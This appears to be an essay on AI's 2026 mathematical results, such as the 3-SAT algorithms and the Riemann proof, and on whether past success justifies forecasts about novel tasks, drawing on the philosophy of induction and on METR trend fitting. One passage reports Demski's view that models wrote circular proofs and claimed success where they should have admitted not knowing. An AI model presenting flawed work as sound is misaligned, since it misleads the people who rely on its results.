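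Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and researchers have found better methods over the years. As of August 2026 the record was about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). That equals 2 to the power 0.386n, so the best method behaved as if it had to search a little over a third of the switches exhaustively. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this fraction could not shrink all the way to zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state the hypothesis in this form:

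There is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time.

Hundreds of papers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems, in areas from databases to genomics, have no fast solution. The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic both run in time

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n. For any ε > 0, the running time eventually drops below 2^(εn), so the hypothesis is false. The algorithms also count all valid settings, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

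*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with an example small enough to check by hand. The example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, we could count the valid settings for each rule separately and multiply the counts, which takes vastly less work on large problems. Both rules involve switch 2, so we can't use that method here.

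The method introduces a dial, T, that gradually rewires the second rule. Wherever that rule refers to switch 2, it now refers to a blend: (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. With this change, the count becomes

count(T) = 5 − 2T

At T = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits into two independent parts. One has three valid settings and the other has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The count follows a straight line as the dial turns, so its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to calculate the answer at T = 0, which is 5. The real algorithm uses a curve instead of a line and splits the problem at several dial positions.

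Large problems never split completely, so each group of switches has to pass summary information to the others, and the algorithm must try every combination of summaries. It also has to count within each group and work out how steeply the curve is changing. The difficulty is that speeding up any one of these jobs tends to slow down another. Dias and Lima regard the construction that keeps all three fast as the method's central technical step. An appendix to OpenAI's preprint gets a slightly better running time with a different method that combines tables of numbers along a network. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes Anthropic's algorithm as a network method too.

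Humans contributed little to the discovery. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on the same day, and the company had it checked the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* reports that three researchers then spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable before its release.

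Many of the tools were already known. Dias and Lima trace counting through polynomial identities back to work by Leslie Valiant, and the step that breaks a large problem into simpler ones is an established technique. Reconstructing a curve from a few of its values and slopes is older still. The new parts seem to be the dial and the construction that balances the costs. If so, the model combined known methods in a way that specialists had missed for 27 years, which would be a good result for any human researcher.

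Similar proofs from two companies' models appeared on the same day, and Impagliazzo told reporters that he was shocked by the timing. The similarity is unlikely to be luck, so the solution was probably close to what a strong system would try given the existing literature. But a result can be original even if two people discover it at around the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

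The new algorithms bring no practical gain. Dias and Lima worked out the constants hidden in OpenAI's proof and found that, for problems with a few rules per switch, it guarantees no improvement over trying every setting until the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Majdoddin found that methods of Anthropic's type cannot help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The results also do limited damage to existing theory. Brunner and colleagues show that the new algorithms do not refute an older, weaker conjecture from 1990, which supports many of the same conclusions with slightly smaller exponents. The AI results overturned a belief that most experts held, but Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years and told AFP (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that he felt vindicated.

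### New ideas and new combinations

Some unsolved problems can be solved without new ideas. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how plentiful its rational solutions are, and mathematicians have long competed to find curves of high rank. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. The curves were new, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more record curves will not settle the question.

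The quasi-Riemann proof falls somewhere in between. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says it contains many things that people "had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it took a completely different approach.

Another way to judge the proof is against what experts expected beforehand. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If they were right, the proof must contain one or the other. But they may have been wrong, and the proof may be an extremely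 long argument made of known parts.

The Riemann proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean code, but it could turn out to be reasonably compact once people have extracted its ideas. Machine-written Lean is evidently very wordy. In September Claude needed 13 million lines to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s in a few hundred pages. Understanding AI also reports a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI and announced hours after Alpöge's. If that draft is correct, the problem was also within human reach in 2026.

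Some of the argument about recombination arises because the word is too broad to separate AI proofs from human ones. During Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's debate with Demski, an audience member suggested that language models might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. Every theorem in mathematics follows from axioms that people already accept, so every proof is a recombination in this sense. A better test is whether a proof introduces concepts that mathematicians then find useful elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen used a similar standard when he predicted that language models would probably not originate many such concepts. Mathematicians had only begun to look for new concepts in the Riemann proof in late November, so his prediction was still open.

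Demski's complaint from mid-2025 about circular proofs has held up less well. In his experience, newer models only made the errors harder to spot, but Lean would have rejected any proof with such an error. Demski also suspected that the models weren't basically unable to reason, and that the errors came from training that rewarded them for satisfying the user's request even when they should have said they didn't know. The autumn results fit that explanation. They don't show that the errors have become rare, because a system connected to a proof checker can make thousands of mistakes and discard them all.

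Researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra Computing asked Claude Mythos 5 to design eight building blocks for quantum programs and used another program to check and score each design. In seven of the eight cases, Claude beat the best published design on both measures of size. In the eighth, it worked for 53 hours and found a way to run a known method in reverse without storing the history of its steps, which nobody had managed before. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, Claude tended to prefer well-known approaches in early trials. The researchers had to push it to look for new ones by making it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally telling it to think more broadly.

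### Failed attempts and the cost of success

AI companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely list the ones their models fail to solve, so a rise in announced solutions may not mean that the models have improved. If companies tried 100 open problems one year and solved two, then tried 10,000 the next year and solved 200, the number of solved problems would rise a hundredfold while the success rate stayed at 2%.

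The Intrinsic Perspective made a related objection to the Erdős result. OpenAI's announcement implied that its unreleased model was more capable than earlier models, but a mathematician then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use. Unless older models were tested on the same problem, nobody could tell whether the result came from a better model, a longer search through Erdős's many problems or an unusually easy target. The objection is sound, although the repeat was easier than the original because the mathematician already knew which problem to choose and that it could be solved.

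Results on famous problems are less open to the objection about selective reporting, because companies did not choose the list. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and six were still unsolved at the start of 2026. By the end of November, AI had solved or helped to solve two of them, Navier–Stokes and Riemann. It had also proved part of a third, the existence of the quantum theories described by the Yang–Mills equations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. With only six unsolved problems on the list, these successes could not have been picked from thousands of attempts at different problems. The Stanford mathematician's repeated test and Litt's remark also suggest that such successes would have been out of reach in 2025. A real and very large improvement in AI is by far the best explanation.

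These results show that AI has made some progress on open problems, but not whether that progress has kept pace with benchmark scores. Open problems have no common scale of difficulty, and a problem's age mostly reflects how hard people have worked on it. For example, there is no sensible way to calculate how many "doublings" separate Schmitt's problem from the Riemann hypothesis.

The amount of computation also matters, and companies seldom disclose it. RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* gives figures for one run in the summer of 2026, in which an Anthropic employee with no special mathematical training asked a model to prove a conjecture more than 150 years old. Over a day and a half, the model tried 650 ideas, used 60 subagents and produced 31 million tokens. Two Anthropic mathematicians confirmed the model's results, although the million-dollar prize for the full problem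 remained unclaimed.

Trying hundreds of ideas is very effective when a computer can check the answers. If each idea has a one in 1,000 chance of working and the chances are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 48%

If each idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, 5,000 independent ideas have a more than 99% chance of including a correct one. A system that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000 can do excellent mathematics if a reliable check picks out the correct answer. The same system would be nearly useless in a field where an expert needs a week to judge each idea. A proof found this way is as good as any other, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in most other research.

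### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because they saw solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

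Mathematicians used to be able to treat the solution of a famous problem as a sign that understanding had advanced, because the person who solved it nearly always had to develop new theory along the way. AI can produce a solution without that advance in understanding. Alpöge released his proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepted it as true while saying that he did not yet understand it, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). A computer verified Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture, but Anthropic stated that no human mathematician had checked it. Impagliazzo told AFP that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind the solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself. OpenAI largely conceded this point in *Working with academic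 communities to build scientific understanding*, where it called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

The objection is mainly about what mathematics is for, but it also affects what we can infer about AI from these results. When a person proves a theorem, we can infer a good deal about what else they can do, because we know how humans arrive at proofs. A machine might prove the same theorem without the general insight a person would have needed. If so, the proof is poor evidence of what else the machine can do.

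People have since gained insight from at least one of the machine proofs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues reworked a family of earlier results and used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to help develop and check details of their own proofs. Impagliazzo expects that humans will be left to verify and explain AI's solutions, but perhaps only until next year.

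### Research that no computer can check

Outside mathematics and programming, AI's best-known scientific results are mostly proposals. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes two. Google's Co-Scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. The hypothesis was not new to the world, but it may count as originary in Benson-Tilsen's sense, which includes reinventions. Another system, Robin, suggested a glaucoma drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness, and people ran the laboratory experiments. More recently, OpenAI's agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes and identified possible biological mechanisms, which scientists have yet to test.

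Practical discoveries that are easy to check have clearly increased. METR found that reports of security flaws in widely used software rose far faster in 2026 than in 2025. Researchers can test whether a claimed flaw lets an attacker in, so AI has much the same advantage here as in mathematics, where results can also be checked.

People can misjudge research ideas that haven't been tested. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked more than 100 language-processing researchers to write research ideas or to review ideas without knowing which came from AI. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the finished projects. Scores for the AI's ideas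 then fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, on both novelty and effectiveness, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared. Some ideas had evidently looked original only because nobody had tried to make them work. Both studies used models from 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date, but there is still reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas.

In a July 2026 preprint described by R&D World, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers and kept their own findings off the web. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to review the literature, run experiments and write a paper. The original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They blamed poor judgement about what is worth publishing, uncreative responses when a research design ran into trouble, and difficulty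 abandoning dead ends, among other things.

Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach to it. The agents were also older than the models behind the October and November proofs. Even so, they failed at decisions that a mathematician with a proof checker can largely avoid having to make. Lean rejects a faulty proof within minutes or hours, but no program could detect that the agents' experiment was not worth finishing.

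## What could justify projecting past success onto newer tasks

By late 2026, AI was succeeding at new questions of familiar kinds and at many open problems whose answers a computer can check. Whether this record supports a forecast about other new tasks is a question about induction, which philosophers have debated since the eighteenth century.

### Hume's problem applies to every forecast

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, David Hume asked what reason he had to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish him just because earlier ones had. He could see the bread's colour and texture, but not what made it nourishing. He argued that all such inferences assume that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone cannot justify this assumption, because we can imagine without contradiction that nature changes and that something just like snow falls from the clouds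 but tastes of salt. Experience cannot justify it either, because every argument from experience already relies on it.

Hume's argument about induction cannot settle the dispute between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, because it applies to forecasts of no change as much as to forecasts of rapid progress. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies the induction about AI, which sounds like Hume's question. But a sceptic who expects AI to keep failing at truly novel tasks because it has failed so far is also projecting the past into the future. Hume himself wrote that only "a fool or madman" would reject the authority of experience.

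The more useful question is why some inductions are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this the characterization problem and says it seems to have "no rewarding general answer", though there are interesting partial ones.

### Two descriptions of the same record

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past cases can support conflicting predictions even if we grant that the future will resemble the past. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if examined before some future date T, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the past cases equally well, but they disagree about every emerald first examined after T. Goodman called a property projectible if its past instances support predictions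 about future ones. "Green" seems to be projectible and "grue" does not, and Goodman's riddle is to explain why.

There are also two ways to describe AI's record:

- AI succeeds at tasks of rising novelty.
- AI succeeds at tasks within reach of its training data.

Both descriptions fit AI's past successes. Models won olympiad medals after decades of published problems, mastered the ARC puzzles once imitations were plentiful, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis largely with known tools. The descriptions differ about future tasks that have no past papers, no imitations and no known tools that would solve them. AI will solve such tasks in time if the rising-novelty description is right, but if the within-reach description is right, it will keep failing at them until someone brings them within reach.

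The within-reach description need not mean that models only repeat what they have read. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) rejects that view because models trained only to predict the next word can solve tasks they could not have memorised. It also rejects the opposite view, that larger models simply develop reasoning, because models still fail at tasks that people find trivial. Both findings would fit models whose abilities extend well beyond what they have memorised but still have limits.

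Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. "Green" is projectible because people have used it in many past predictions, while nobody has used "grue". Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that this solution is inadequate. Entrenchment would also be an odd way to settle the question about AI, because the answer would depend on what engineers have happened to need to predict. They have long relied on the rule that a model does well on inputs like its training data, and hardly anyone has made predictions about "tasks of rising novelty", so entrenchment would favour the sceptics.

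The comparison with grue is also limited. Unlike "grue", an artificial word with an arbitrary date in it, "within reach of its training data" is a sensible hypothesis about how AI works, so we can't dismiss it as contrived. *Goodman's Paradox* describes imaginary cases in which projecting "grue" rather than "green" is reasonable. Suppose, for instance, we knew that every emerald found after T would come from a mine where minerals stain the stones blue. We would then decide which word to project based on what we know about emeralds and mines.

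### Facts that license a prediction

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, built a general account on this idea. He compares two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Inferring the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples has the same form as doing so for wax, but chemists accept the inference about bismuth, while the one about wax is fragile. Norton explains the difference by the fact that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have similar physical properties. "Wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. The inference about bismuth is good because of a fact about elements, not because of its form. Norton calls such a fact a material postulate and thinks every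 sound induction depends on one that holds in its own domain. Even the fact about elements has exceptions, since sulphur has several forms with different melting points.

A few samples of bismuth are enough to establish the melting point of the rest, because bismuth is a single element. "Novel task" looks more like "wax", a word for many substances with different melting points. Novel tasks include unseen items, unfamiliar formats and unsolved problems. In the experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, models that did surprisingly well on one unfamiliar test did not reliably do so on another. A few successes on novel tasks are therefore weak evidence about the rest.

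"Open problem with a checkable proof" is a better category. Although these problems vary enormously in difficulty, a system can discard the ideas that fail in all of them. That is a reason to expect AI to solve more of them, but not to expect it to become good at deciding which experiments are worth running.

Projecting past success onto novel tasks would be justified if a single general ability produced success on both familiar and novel tasks, and training kept increasing it. Benchmark scores would then support predictions about novel tasks, much as measurements of a few samples of bismuth support predictions about other samples. A weaker fact would be that developers can always find a way to train AI on the next kind of task. That would support a forecast about the AI industry, but not about how a given model handles a kind of task it wasn't trained on.

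John Worrall (2010), in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction*, argues that Norton's local inductions still involve general principles, and that justifying those principles threatens to bring back Hume's problem. Chemists, after all, inferred the uniformity of elements from samples. Norton replies in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that the facts of a mature science support one another in a dense network, with no need for ever more general principles. Scientists can also adopt a hypothesis provisionally, as long as they later find independent support for it.

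I find no need to settle that dispute for chemistry to see its bearing here: AI research does not yet have such a network.

Chemists can generalize from a few samples of bismuth to the rest because chemical theory explains why samples of an element share properties. Nobody has a theory of "general ability" that would similarly justify projecting AI's past success onto newer tasks. A forecaster can provisionally assume that such an ability exists, but has to say what would test that assumption.

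### Choosing a reference class

Another way to forecast is to find similar past cases, called a reference class, and count how often they had the outcome in question. But every event belongs to many reference classes, and they can give different forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI mastered 18 of 20 benchmarks within five years of their release, that 8 of 20 promising technologies achieved their main goal in five years, and that researchers solved 2 of 20 famous conceptual problems in that time. We would estimate the chance of AGI within five years at 90%, 40% or 10%, depending on whether we classed it with the benchmarks, the technologies or the conceptual problems.

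Demski raised this problem when Benson-Tilsen said that most people never have even one idea of the kind AGI still needs. Demski asked what reference class that claim came from. In his experience, a programmer can make a typical algorithm 10 or 100 times faster through a series of small improvements. He also asked why existing AI progress should not be the reference class for future AI progress, and acknowledged that this was more or less the question they had been debating.

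Each class has a weakness. Benchmarks are goals that someone can score, and much of the work an AGI would have to do is hard to score. For technologies, the answer depends on how broadly we define the class. Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double repeatedly, from one to eight, and predicts a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented engines. The history of vehicles therefore supports optimism about AI in general more than optimism about AI built with present methods.

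The rate of scientific breakthroughs has changed. People solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years after the list appeared, and AI then solved or helped to solve two more in 2026. The earlier base rate is therefore a poor guide to how often breakthroughs will happen now that AI can do such work.

Norton's theory suggests choosing a reference class by the facts that control how fast its members progress. Demski named some plausible ones: how much effort people have already put in, whether related technologies are improving, and how easily researchers can tell whether an idea works. These factors differ between parts of AGI. For example, feedback is quick when an AI writes code but slow when it chooses a research programme. It therefore makes more sense to forecast the parts separately than to look for one class that fits them all.

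### Forward in time and outward in novelty

Hume asked why we should extend past experience "to future times, and to other objects". The argument for short timelines involves both extensions, which are separate steps.

| | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI | Already measured | Requires a step outward in novelty |
| AI in five years | Requires a step forward in time | Requires both steps |

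Extrapolating progress forward in time and extrapolating it to new kinds of task can each fail without the other. Time horizons on software tasks could keep doubling for five years while AI got no better at new kinds of task. Or progress could stop tomorrow, and people could still discover that today's models can do many things nobody had tried. Lindy's law, a rule for guessing how long something of unknown cause will last, can help only with extrapolating forward in time.

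The philosopher Toby Ord (2024) distinguishes three kinds of estimation in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. Interpolation estimates what lies between known points, and extrapolation estimates what lies beyond them in a direction they already cover. Ord adds hyperpolation, which estimates what lies in a direction that none of the points cover.

Suppose we have measured AI's success in 2024, 2025 and 2026, always on familiar tasks. Writing each measurement as (year, novelty), the data are at (2024, 0), (2025, 0) and (2026, 0). Ord's definitions depend on which new points we can reach by a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights that add up to 1:

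- Interpolation uses weights between 0 and 1. The point (2025.5, 0) is halfway between two measurements.
- Extrapolation allows any weights. The point (2030, 0) is 3 times (2026, 0) minus 2 times (2024, 0).
- Hyperpolation covers everything else. No weights can produce (2030, 1), because every measurement has a novelty of 0.

Hyperpolation sounds hopeless, but Ord shows that it can work. Suppose scientists measure a wavy curve along a line and find that its height is

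f(x) = cos √(x² + 400)

The 400 in cos √(x² + 400) looks arbitrary. If we replace it with y², where y is distance in a new direction, we get cos √(x² + y²), which describes circular ripples on a pond. The original curve is a slice through the ripples 20 units from the centre. The whole pattern is simpler than the slice, which is a reason to believe in it. Ord stresses that infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve, so the data alone can't determine which surface is right.

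A single general ability could play the role of the ripples, as a simple explanation of success on many familiar tests that would also cover unfamiliar ones. But the within-reach description is about as simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. Ord also describes a cruder method, copying the known curve unchanged into the new direction. For AI, this amounts to assuming that novelty makes no difference, as Benson-Tilsen suspects many confident forecasters do.

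Benson-Tilsen describes each new idea as another dimension, on which people start at or near zero. Demski uses a single dimension, comparing AI to water that has been rising exponentially behind a dam and is now several feet deep. In this analogy, it is reasonable to worry about a flood even without knowing the dam's exact height. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect because people disagree about what the water level represents.

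AI's results on open problems give us some data off the line of familiar tasks. If we add one measurement at (2026, 0.5), weighted sums can reach every point on the chart, so the forecast for (2030, 1) counts as an extrapolation. But one measurement should not raise our confidence that much, and novelty probably has more than one dimension. We can learn a lot from the 2026 proofs about how AI does on unsolved problems with checkable answers, but much less about its ability to invent concepts or choose good questions.

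In 2024 Ord also suggested that a weak ability to hyperpolate was limiting AI models' creativity, citing their apparent lack of any new results in mathematics or science. That evidence no longer holds, and his account of evolution may help explain what changed. Evolution reaches new forms of life because mutations can specify organisms unlike any that exist, and the environment then tests them. Similarly, a model can write an argument unlike any in its training data, and a proof checker can then test whether it works. Where there is no quick test, the difficulty Ord identified in judging quality far from known examples may well remain.

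Models can almost certainly do more than interpolate in the literal sense, though some sceptics deny this in a simpler version of the within-reach view. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when data have many dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the old ones, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, suppose there are 1,000 examples with 1,000 independent measurements each. A new example cannot lie between the others if it sets a record high or low on any measurement. The chance of a record is about 0.2% for each measurement, so the chance of setting no records is only about 14%. With 5,000 measurements, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Models often do well on examples that set records, so the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation does not mark the limit of what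 they can do.

### The missing update

When AI succeeds at a task that seemed to require general intelligence, people usually conclude that AI is more general than they thought. Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that they should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they thought. He calls this second conclusion the missing update. *Process vs. Product*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, similarly argues that models' impressive results are as much evidence of shallow tasks as of deep models.

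Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Let G mean that an AI has general ability and S that it succeeds at some task. Then

P(G given S) = P(G) × P(S given G) / [P(G) × P(S given G) + P(not G) × P(S given not G)]

As an invented example, suppose we start with a 0.3 probability that the AI has general ability, and a 0.9 probability that it would succeed if it did. The probability of general ability after we see the AI succeed depends on how likely an AI without general ability would be to succeed.

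| Chance of success without general ability | Probability of general ability after a success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |

The same success can raise the probability of general ability from 0.3 to 0.79 or barely change it, depending on how likely a system without general ability was to succeed. In practice, we are also unsure of that likelihood. Suppose that, before the test, we think it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. After the success, the probability of general ability rises to 0.52, and the probability that the task was the easier kind rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Someone who updates only the probability of general ability will be overconfident about the next task.

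A long list of successes may be no better evidence of general ability than a single success. If an AI without general ability has a 0.6 chance of succeeding at each of five tasks, and the chances are independent, five successes raise the probability of general ability to 0.76. But if one hidden cause, such as training on similar material, made it succeed at all five, they count as a single success and the probability stays at 0.39. Benson-Tilsen makes a related argument that a growing collection of mastered tasks is not steadily growing evidence of general intelligence, though he admitted that the reasoning was unclear to him.

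He also thinks people apply to language models an inference that works for humans. A person who talks fluently about category theory almost certainly has a feel for the mathematics and can recognise the same structures elsewhere. In the terms of the example, fluency without understanding is rare in people, perhaps 0.1 or less, but may be common in language models.

Narrow systems offer a way to estimate how likely an AI without general ability is to succeed at a task. The specialised program that won the 2026 ARC contest did well on version 2's puzzles without general ability, so a chatbot's similar score is weak evidence that it has any. No narrow system has come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, so a chatbot's proof of it would be stronger evidence, although nobody knows how likely a large but limited system would be to find one.

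Demski accepted much of this. In 2016 he had privately given deep learning, the technology behind language models, even odds of being the right approach to AGI, and he had expected conversational fluency to come with more real understanding than it did. But the surprise also made him more sceptical that AI needs deep, once-a-century insights, because simply making models larger had achieved more than he expected. The same observation can therefore lower our estimates of both how general AI is and how hard the remaining progress will be.

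### Redrawing the line

When Benson-Tilsen dismissed the experiment in which a model worked out the code of an unnamed function, Demski said the dismissal felt like "god-of-the-gaps arguing". In religious debate, the phrase describes crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, and retreating each time science explains more. Demski worried that anyone who draws a line around "creativity" may be picking out the things AI has not done yet and mistaking them for something fundamental. Benson-Tilsen replied that Demski had probably misunderstood the experiment.

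The last row of the table shows when the charge is fair. Suppose a sceptic says before a test that an AI without general ability has a 0.1 chance of passing, then decides after the AI passes that the chance was really 0.9. The sceptic's probability of general ability stays at 0.3, and would stay there however many tests AI passed if the sceptic did this each time. Leaving the probability unchanged is justified only if the sceptic had doubts about the task beforehand or can point to new evidence, such as a narrow system that also passes.

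Optimists can make the same mistake with failures. Demski compares AI research to a game of whack-a-mole with unlimited retries, in which developers fix one weakness after another. He may be right, but if he treats every failure as one more weakness that developers will fix, no failure can lower his estimate.

Both men did make predictions. Benson-Tilsen predicted that language models would probably not do "insightful science" on their own in the next few years. Many people would say that Claude did so when it found the core of its algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, and the prediction's wording doesn't show why they would be wrong. His prediction about training data is much easier to judge. He later restated it to say that a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40 will not match the leading models of 2025.

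Demski expected the models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a bright PhD student interesting. He also thought that models could not keep improving at proving theorems without eventually inventing new abstractions as they reasoned. He said that a lack of "crazy stuff" by around 2030 would be some evidence against deep learning as a route to dangerous AI. The date is useful, but "crazy stuff" is as vague as "insightful science".

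To make the within-reach description testable, its supporters have to define reach before they see the results. They could use the number of similar examples in the training data, though the amount of public code poorly predicted scores in obscure programming languages. They would then name tasks outside that reach and predict that models will still fail them on a given date, unless developers train on something similar first. Supporters of the rising-novelty description also have to commit to a prediction, such as that the penalty for unfamiliarity will not grow over the next few generations of models. Independent designers would choose the test formats in advance and report the results whatever the outcome. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* did something close to this by describing the failures that raised doubts about models, then revising those doubts when a newer model did better.

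Both sides also need to attach probabilities to their predictions. If one side gives AI a 0.8 chance of passing a test and the other gives it 0.2, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the first side's theory by four. A neutral observer who gave that theory a probability of 0.3 would then raise it to 0.63. If both sides say 0.8, the result doesn't help anyone decide between them, however impressive it is.

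## Extending a curve when its causes are unknown

Forecasters have to decide how long AI's measured progress will continue, even if they ignore whether it extends to novel tasks. AI's time horizon, as measured by METR, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but exponential growth can't continue forever. In 2026, critics and defenders of the trend argued over whether the data already show when growth will slow, and what to assume if they don't.

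### Why early data hide the ceiling

A quantity y grows exponentially if it grows in proportion to its size:

dy/dt = k·y

The number k sets the pace. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that first looks exponential and later levels off. The best-known kind, the logistic curve, adds a damping term:

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half of L, and then slows.

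In this invented example, three time horizons start at one hour and at first roughly double each period.

| Period | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods, the lowest of the three curves gives a horizon about 7% below the highest. METR's estimates can be off by a factor of two, so nobody could tell the curves apart at that point. Seven periods later, the highest horizon is 11 times the lowest.

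More data points help less than one might expect. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook generated noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, then used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software produced no estimate when the points came from the early part of the curve, or even when they ran up to the inflection point. When they ran up to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. These fits also had the advantage of assuming the correct type of curve.

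Real processes may not follow a logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a sigmoid whose damping term has no effect until the curve reaches half its ceiling. Up to that point the curve is purely exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then would not show where it will level off.

Sandberg and colleagues also found that sigmoid fits err consistently, tending to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. For example, a paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect about 14 million people worldwide in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the real number was at least ten times as high. They recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping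 will set in quickly.

Knowing what causes a curve can reveal a limit that the data don't show. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that a disease cannot infect more people than there are. An epidemic therefore has a known maximum even when its turning point is very uncertain. Nobody knows of a comparable maximum for AI's time horizon.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had reported that such a fit puts the inflection point far in the future, but this one put it at 6 June 2025, about eight months before the paper was published.

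They also offered an account of why growth might stop. In their second model, an AI's horizon is a product of two components:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

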